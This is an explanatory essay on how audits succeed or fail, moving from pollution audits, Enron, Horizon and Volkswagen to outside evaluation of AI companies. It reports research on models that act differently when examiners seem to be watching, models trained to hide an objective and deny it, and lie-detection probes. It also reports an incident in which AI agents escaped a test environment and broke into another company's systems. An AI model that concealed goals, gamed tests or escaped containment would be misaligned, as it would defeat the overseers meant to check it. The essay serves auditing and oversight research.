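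Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The visits and laboratory work would have cost an auditor more than that, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless and hardly looked at them. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator ignored them, but lost.

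The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to submit this type of audit. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, set in advance and high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency measured a random sample of each auditor's readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that any reading had a 20% chance of a re-check, but not when the agency would come.
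4. From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the same agencies made unannounced visits to a random sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what was really there.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false figures were just under the limit, presumably because a plant that passes narrowly attracts less attention than one that seems very clean. Under the new system, false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6% of audits. Auditors still reported less pollution than the re-checks found, but the gap was 50% to 70% smaller.

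If half of all readings really exceed the limit and auditors always pass plants that comply, a plant over the limit would pass 58% of the time under the old system, so a pass would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 in favour of compliance. Under the new system, the ratio would be about 8.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' circumstances, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The accuracy of Lackey's schoolteacher depended on the school board in the same way. So a buyer can't judge how truthful an audit will be from the firm's reputation alone.

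About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed every plant and found that those in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and those plants now had reason to expect it to find out.

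### What the experiment cannot separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Plants could no longer dismiss auditors they disliked, but the auditors also earned more and perhaps took more care because they had more to lose. The re-checks may have worked by making auditors afraid of losing their place in the scheme, even in the first year, when the researchers had announced no penalty. Some evidence suggests that the second year's pay for accuracy helped separately, but that evidence does not come from a random comparison. A regulator who copied only the cheapest part could not count on the same result.

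The result also comes from one industry in one state. Duflo and colleagues mention other research suggesting that payment matters elsewhere. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and often the borrower pays them. One study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to charge borrowers upfront. This stops a borrower from withholding payment when it dislikes the rating, but the borrower can still go elsewhere next time.

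Pollution is also unusually easy to audit, because it has a legal limit and instruments can measure it. When an audit requires more judgment, a false report is harder to recognise, sometimes even for the person writing it.

### How honest auditors drift

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in "Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits" (2002) that most bad audits come from unconscious bias. An accountant has to decide, for example, whether a cost belongs in this year's accounts or can be spread over ten years. When the rules permit either answer, people tend to find the reasons for the one they want more convincing, and they sincerely believe they are being fair. In one experiment, Bazerman and his colleagues asked professional auditors to judge several ambiguous sets of accounts. Although no money was at stake, those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30%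 more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

The bias can grow over the years. An auditor who lets a small exaggeration through may see a slightly larger one the next year and judge it against the one she accepted. Objecting would mean admitting her earlier mistake. By then she also knows the client's staff, but not the investors who would suffer.

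Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron hired many of its accountants from Andersen. When Carl Bass, an Andersen partner, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account. We can't know how much of this was unconscious, though Andersen employees later shredded Enron documents deliberately. But the example shows that a client can get rid of a troublesome auditor without dismissing the firm.

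The Gujarat results are a weak test of the idea that these biases are too deep for incentives to change. The same auditors became more truthful when the rules changed, but an auditor who invents a reading just below the limit knows it is false, and random assignment also cut many of the ties that might have biased him. The threat of punishment can deter deliberate lying, but it does little to correct a bias that an auditor doesn't know she has. She needs to have less at stake in the answer, or a second opinion from someone who has never met the client.

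American lawmakers did some of this after Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors of public companies, and restricted the other services those auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, also supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt that proposal. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. When Duflo and colleagues published their results in 2013, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

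### Who audits the auditor

If a source needs an auditor, it seems that the auditor needs one too, and so on forever. The re-checks in Gujarat suggest a way out. Suppose a false report gains an auditor an amount *g*, in saved work or future business, and someone re-checks each report with probability *q*. If a re-check always exposes a false report, and exposure costs the auditor *L*, honesty pays when

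*q* × *L* > *g*

With a 20% chance of a re-check, honesty is the better choice for the auditor only if the loss from exposure is more than five times the gain from lying. If a false report is worth 20,000 rupees, for example, exposure has to cost the auditor more than 100,000 rupees in future fees. If a re-check exposes only half the false reports, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain.

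Repeated lying is even riskier. A Gujarat audit team may take on 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports, and each had a separate 20% chance of a re-check, it would have less than a 4% chance of escaping every re-check. A single mismatch proves little, because pollution changes from week to week. But a dishonest auditor's readings will nearly all be too low, whereas an honest auditor's will be too high about as often as they are too low.

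Re-checking is also cheap compared with auditing everything twice. If a second agency re-checks a fifth of the audits, a third re-checks a fifth of those, and so on without end, the total work is

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1.25

times the work of the original audits. So even an infinite chain of auditors would add only a quarter to the work. Nobody needs an infinite chain, though, if at some point it reaches a person who wants the truth and can check it. A regulator in Gujarat who doubts the technical agency can take an instrument to a chimney.

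The regress is harder to stop when the people at the end of the chain cannot measure anything themselves. One remedy is to publish the evidence as well as the verdict. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for doing this with AI. Ajeya Cotra has investigated AI companies for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and she wants outside scientists to be able to read METR's reports and form their own views. They would still have to trust that METR is not lying about what it saw, but they would not have to trust its judgment. This would make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent, and harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

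Cotra also doubts that "auditing" is yet the right word for much of this work. An auditor in Gujarat compares a reading with a limit, whereas AI companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. If she is right, re-checking an AI audit would often produce a scientific disagreement instead of exposing a lie. Some parts could still work as they did in Gujarat. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of a model. Or someone could plant a known fault in a model and see whether the evaluators report it. The economist David Rahman has proposed a similar test, in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the person paid to watch it notices.

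### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September. The companies have since signed agreements with several evaluators, on quite different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six-person team equipment and a place to work. METR staff also worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October on a study of how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its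 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the models.

For that study, Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR used this right because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

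Anthropic's other main evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The work includes testing models for dangerous behaviour and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work. It also says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

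Accenture has far more staff than a nonprofit, but its incentives make it a less obvious choice. It earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and a frightening report might put those customers off. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets these criteria will depend largely on who pays for its evaluations and how much other business it does with Anthropic.

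OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives detailed terms for one of them, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. Its staff get six weeks at OpenAI to examine the company's own tests for problems such as deception. They may use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and read the reasoning the models write before they answer. OpenAI decides whether they can see more, and it approves the staff whom Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

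Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about OpenAI's unreleased models. The complete version goes to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Transluce will also disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

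Apollo Research studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine attempts to control them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes some of the pilot's conditions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell its readers so.

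METR's assessment for OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within the access the two have agreed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, analyses the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an audit. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign, but a firm may have a reason to please a client that might one day want to buy it.

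The table compares two of the AI arrangements with the two systems in Gujarat:

| Decision | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR's study at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | OpenAI and Transluce, by agreement; OpenAI also approves the staff |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Not Anthropic, apart from free use of its models | Not OpenAI, apart from computing and equipment |
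| Can the client avoid an unwelcome auditor? | Yes, by hiring another | No | Yes, by not inviting it back | Yes, by not inviting it back |
| Who can check the work? | The regulator, which seldom did | An agency that re-measures a random sample | Readers, using the evidence that Anthropic lets METR publish | A board committee, and readers of the redacted report |
| What can the client keep from readers? | Nothing from the regulator | Nothing from the regulator | Any non-public information | Non-public information and all results on unreleased models |

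The AI companies' payment arrangements are better than those of the old Gujarat system, but the companies can withhold more. They also still choose their own auditors, which the experiment stopped the plants from doing.

### Whether these evaluators are independent

Many researchers thought OpenAI's terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and it expects to deepen the arrangements over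 time.

More contact with a company can make auditors less independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless as none. But he also warns that auditors who get a badge and a desk, and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, will find it hard to criticise their new friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Krywko reports both views in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

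This is Bazerman's worry again, and it is hard to dismiss given that Andersen had offices at Enron. But keeping auditors out of the building would also keep them from learning what employees know. It may be better to have one team work inside and another, which has never met the staff, review the first team's evidence and draft the conclusions. Changing the inside team regularly would also help, although Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation is not enough when the client still picks the next auditor.

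METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Some of the friendships predate the agreements. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Curi adds that a lead outside investigator of an incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

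The companies and some safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small field, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating their models. That is true, and an evaluator with no ties might not know where to look. But an evaluator needs both expertise and independence, and neither can replace the other. A public list of each evaluator's ties would let readers judge for themselves, and a company could keep people from investigating their own friends.

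METR also says that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. This removes the simplest motive for pleasing them, but an evaluator they don't pay still needs access that only they can give. If its reputation and its donors' support depend on that access, it may hesitate to write a report that would lead a company to withdraw it. The auditors in Gujarat became more truthful while earning good fees, so a client's control over an auditor's pay matters more than the pay itself. AI companies could pay into a common fund, which an outside body would use to hire evaluators and assign them to companies.

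Gyges's main objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot tell its supervisor to leave. Transluce's visit lasts six weeks, and although both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027, they have not settled the details. A company that disliked the first report could therefore offer worse terms for the second without breaking an agreement.

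If a company dropped its evaluator after a critical report, anyone who learned of it would have reason to suspect the company. The risk of suspicion deters the company only if people are likely to notice, and they are less likely to notice a slow reduction in access than a dismissal. It is therefore worth giving the evaluator the right to disclose requests that the company refuses.

Critics think the companies' right to redact undermines all of this. Amodei has said that Anthropic would remove only security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, and never a finding just because it is unfavourable. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The promise is hard to enforce because the same passage can easily be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive. The right to disclose redactions stops a company from passing off a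 censored report as complete, but readers still cannot see what is missing.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use. For other findings, a fixed publication deadline would prevent the company from holding back an unwelcome report until it no longer matters.

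### What the law requires

A law could make a company accept an auditor, but the main laws on advanced AI mostly don't. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. He signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

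The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They are exempt if a model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none. Signing is voluntary, but it is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The company still chooses the evaluator, as in the old Gujarat system.

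In September 2026 the White House relied on a voluntary framework, and Curi found general agreement that Washington was unlikely to act soon. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Henry Papadatos, who directs the safety organisation SaferAI, welcomes what the companies are doing, but says that "it's only based on their goodwill and I don't think that's sufficient".

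## How much of the system an auditor needs to see

Even an honest auditor can report only on what she was able to examine. Suppose the seller of the cracked house lets your surveyor look at it from the street but not go inside. The surveyor can tell you whether the roof sags, but not whether there is damp behind the plaster. Even inspecting the inside may not show whether the seller hid an earlier repair, because the proof may be a builder's invoice.

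It helps an auditor to start with the question and look for evidence that would differ depending on the answer. If a house would look the same from the street whether or not its foundations were sinking, even a careful surveyor's view from the street has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can only give a system inputs and see its outputs, as anyone using a chatbot can. White-box access adds the system's internal workings. For an AI model, these are mainly the weights (the numbers learned in training) and the activations (the numbers computed while processing an input). Grey-box access is anything in between. For example, an auditor might see the probability the model assigned to each word of its answer, but none of the calculations behind it.

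Some evidence lies outside the system. The training data may show where a model learned a behaviour. Logs, test results and fault reports can show what a system did on a particular day and what its owners knew about it. Staff can explain which of the many records matter. Chiodo, the mathematician who wants auditors to have access to people above all, also told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it cannot audit a role without one.

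| Question | Evidence that could settle it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the system right on ordinary cases? | Its answers to cases with known answers | Black-box |
| Does it approve men's loans more often than women's? | Many decisions about both | Black-box |
| Did a fault cause this particular error? | Logs from that day | Records |
| Has a model learned an aim that it conceals? | Its training data, its activations, and its behaviour in unusual situations | White-box and training data, though black-box tests may be enough |
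| Did the company know about a fault? | Fault reports, messages and interviews | Records and staff |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends access to all of these in proportion to what the audit covers and how much assurance its readers want. It warns against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of an organisation and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, an auditor who tests only a company's public chatbot learns nothing about a model the company uses internally. To protect secrets, the paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises.

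Some audit questions need more access than others, as the investigation of a 2026 break-in shows. AI agents from OpenAI had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved. Good logs might show them what the agents had done, but they would have needed to test the model to find out whether it would do the same again.

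### The Post Office's computer

In 1999 the British Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the sub-postmaster cover it, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. The BBC counts more than 900 people wrongly accused.

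A change in the law made these prosecutions easier. Section 69 of a 1984 act required anyone who relied on a computer's records in court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have instead presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence otherwise. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence, sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not.

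In principle, a defendant needs little evidence to challenge the presumption. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that after a successful challenge, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer's evidence is sound. But a sub-postmaster could see only what appeared on her own terminal, and an article in Computer Weekly points out that the evidence she needed was unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system.

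Horizon could have been right nearly all the time and still have been poor evidence of theft. Suppose in one year a thief causes a shortfall at one branch in a thousand, and a software fault causes a false shortfall at another branch in a thousand. The accounts are then right for 99.9% of branches, but half the shortfalls are false. An expert who tested the software on a week of ordinary transactions would probably have found that everything added up. To tell an honest sub-postmaster from a thief, the court needed to know what the software had done at that person's branch when the shortfall appeared.

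More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together and obtained evidence that earlier defendants had not seen, including Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. The case also revealed that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. In December 2019 the judge found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) adds that the later version, Horizon Online, also showed illusory gains and losses, and that some Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this.

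Most of the evidence that changed the outcome came from records and staff. With access to the software alone, the claimants' experts would have had to search millions of lines of code. They used the error log to work out where to look, and it also helped to show what Fujitsu had known, which they could not have learned from the code.

The legal presumption survived the scandal and was still in place in March 2026. In February, Baroness Chakrabarti had proposed an amendment to restore section 69, but withdrew it after a debate, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. When the House of Lords returned to the subject on 10 March, one peer complained that the minister seemed likely to change the rules of criminal procedure instead of the law, which would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a computer error could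 make their case "without having proper access to the system", according to Parallel Parliament.

The UK government has a reason to hesitate, because the old rule applied to any document a computer produced, which today could include every text message and email. In its call for evidence, it therefore proposed covering only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. For the evidence still covered, a court could require the system's owner to disclose its log of known errors as soon as a defendant disputes the output. This would cost much less than proving the whole system reliable in every case, but it would not help if the owner had not recorded the errors.

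### Cars that passed in the laboratory

In the Volkswagen affair, the laboratory tests were misleading. American regulators measured exhaust while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed. Researchers at West Virginia University then put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

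Volkswagen first blamed technical problems. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new models, it admitted that the cars contained software that detected the laboratory test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers, and turned on the full emission controls only when it detected a test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

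The dirty Volkswagens passed the laboratory test as reliably as clean cars would, so a pass had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Repeating the test or using a more accurate instrument would not have helped, because the exhaust in the laboratory really was clean.

The researchers exposed the problem with black-box access, by measuring the same output under conditions that the car's software did not detect as a test. The regulators might also have found it by demanding the software, if they had known what to look for. The researchers could not determine from their measurements why emissions were high on the road, since a broken part might have had the same effect. To prove that Volkswagen had cheated, the regulators needed the company's admission or an examination of the software.

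Output tests can mislead when a system can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves differently in each. An auditor who suspects this can vary the test conditions, test without warning, or compare the results with records of ordinary use.

### Models that respond to who is asking

People at Volkswagen wrote the software to deceive, but a language model may treat its examiners differently without anyone having intended it. In August 2026, Transluce published evidence that models' answers depend on who seems to be asking. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks under the names of 280 users, including some well-known AI researchers.

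On average, Claude answered the well-known AI researchers slightly more cautiously than ordinary users. Its stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower, and it marked other answers about a tenth of a point lower out of ten. The difference was much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, stated confidence fell by 5 points. Zhong and colleagues then tried her name on 24 models from six families, and 22 of them expressed less confidence than they did to ordinary users.

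In the main experiment, the reasoning that models wrote before answering mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1% of trials. In the comparison across models, Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, mentioned it in 30% of its reasoning. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their answers still changed with the user's identity. An auditor who reads the reasoning and finds no mention of her identity therefore can't conclude that it made no difference.

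Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in these changes, and shifts of one or two points would not overturn most audits. But eight of the ten people who made the most difference were AI safety researchers, who are among those most likely to carry out audits. It would be sensible for an auditor to repeat some of her tests under ordinary users' names and see whether the results differ.

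Chiodo would go further and sample a model's behaviour when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects in Krywko's article that checking random samples does not let you anticipate new problems. Records of ordinary use can show that a model behaves differently outside the test, as the road measurements did for Volkswagen, but not how it would behave in an emergency that has not happened yet.

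### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find an aim that a model had learned to conceal. In a common training method, a program called a reward model scores a language model's answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can get higher scores by exploiting them. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them and to deny doing so. One document claimed that reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate, so the model would put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong. The model also exploited mistakes it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits.

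Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the objective. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model into unusual behaviour, and using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into patterns people can try to interpret.

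The teams with access to the weights also had the training data, so this result cannot show how much the weights contributed, although it is often cited as evidence for white-box access. The data were also unusually revealing because they included documents describing the mistakes the model exploited. An auditor who searches a real model's training data may find nothing so explicit. Only one team had black-box access, and it may have failed because of bad luck or the wrong methods.

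Later work suggests that the methods matter. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a particular country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right.

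When the agent could only chat with the models, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58%. It was a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many different texts, outside the usual conversation format, for the model under investigation to continue. Another successful tool, introduced by Marks and colleagues, made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to keep a secret in its replies may still reveal it there. Neither tool requires access to the model's internals, but a company's public chatbot may not allow either, so "black-box access" can refer to quite different levels of access.

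The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool that altered a model's activations to make it more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a useful tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. The agent was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might do better with the same access. But an auditor who can't interpret activations gains little from seeing them. None of the tools gave the agent the training data, which may be a large part of what the successful teams used in 2025.

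### What access, data and computing power each buy

Companies resist giving auditors access to the inside of their models, partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor could make up for missing access with more data or more computing power. They simulated three kinds of audit, and in each they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied access, data and compute separately. Access was how much of the audited model the probe could see, data was the number of queries or conversations available, and compute was the size of the probe.

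They scored two of the audits by AUROC, the same "area under the curve" that Epic reported for its sepsis model. For lies, AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, not the share of its verdicts that are right. Guessing would score 0.5.

The first audit measured unfairness in 1,650 small models that made yes-or-no predictions. The auditor had to estimate

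*fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |*

from between 4 and 100 queries. Access made little difference here, for a simple reason. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain everything the auditor needs, and the main problem is having too few of them.

In the second audit, a dishonest company answered a query with the model's response to a different case. For example, an auditor might ask about a loan applicant whom a bank's model would reject, and the bank might send back the result for a similar applicant whom the model would approve. If the auditor saw only "approved", the AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the amount of data or compute, because an approval looks the same for every applicant. Seeing the raw score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The layer of the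 network closest to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it retains more information about which applicant the model actually processed.

An auditor who can run the model on her own computer doesn't need to detect this trick, because nobody can swap the answers. So who operates the model during the audit may matter more than how many of its layers the auditor can see.

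In the third audit, Goyal and colleagues looked for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They used conversations in which the model had to say whether a statement was true, and sometimes had instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

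| Audit | More data | More compute | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10 | Reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Swapped answers | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped | Raised AUROC by about 0.19 in total |
| Lies | Raised AUROC by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Raised AUROC by at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations | Raised AUROC by 0.13 for the first hidden layer and at most 0.01 for each further one |

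More data could nearly make up for missing access when detecting lies. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no view of the model's hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer. So if a company refuses to show its model's internals, an auditor could ask for 3,000 conversations instead of 100 and do almost as well as if it had seen one layer. An auditor who can already see one layer has little reason to press for access to the others.

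How much an auditor needs to see, however, depends on the model. The probe could reach 0.91 for Google's Gemma from the text of the replies alone, but only 0.78 for Mistral's model, where the deeper layers also continued to help. A regulator who tested only Gemma might wrongly conclude that auditors never need to look inside a model.

The result that matters most for real audits is that the probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on instructed lies and then tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it normally gave, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing.

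The probes had probably learned, in part, to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. A model that lies for some other reason may not show those effects. More access sometimes made the results on unfamiliar lies worse, and more data usually did, apparently because both let the probe fit the familiar lies more closely. An auditor should therefore test a lie detector on kinds of lies that its makers left out of the training before using it. A company should not get credit for passing a lie detector that has only caught models instructed to lie.

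The first two audits used tiny models with five inputs each, so the exact figures will not carry over to large systems. Other auditing methods might also get more from the same resources. But the study shows that a law requiring "white-box access" for every audit would guarantee more access than some audits need and less than others need.

### A thorough search from outside

Black-box access is often enough for a simple system that an auditor can query as much as she likes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict whether patients would die or become dependent on others. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some treated a known risk factor as protective, and some made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary age, blood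 pressure or time since the stroke.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could see only the models' predictions, and Liu and Yang did not tell it that they had planted anything. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Liu and Yang's own program found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for. They also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two of the unflawed models, but this hardly improved the accuracy of its descriptions.

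The search worked so well because these models had only 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and returned one number. An auditor can invent a patient, change one input at a time, and see how the prediction changes. The models also could not distinguish a test from a real patient. A chatbot accepts any text, so nobody can search its possible inputs in the same way.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that did not hold up. Liu and Yang set a test in advance, and 60% of the 1,089 reports they could check failed it. Most of the failed reports described something real in the model that was too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. An auditor who receives such a list has to check each item by querying the model again, which was easy in this study but is much harder in a court case or a hospital.

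### Whether accuracy is enough

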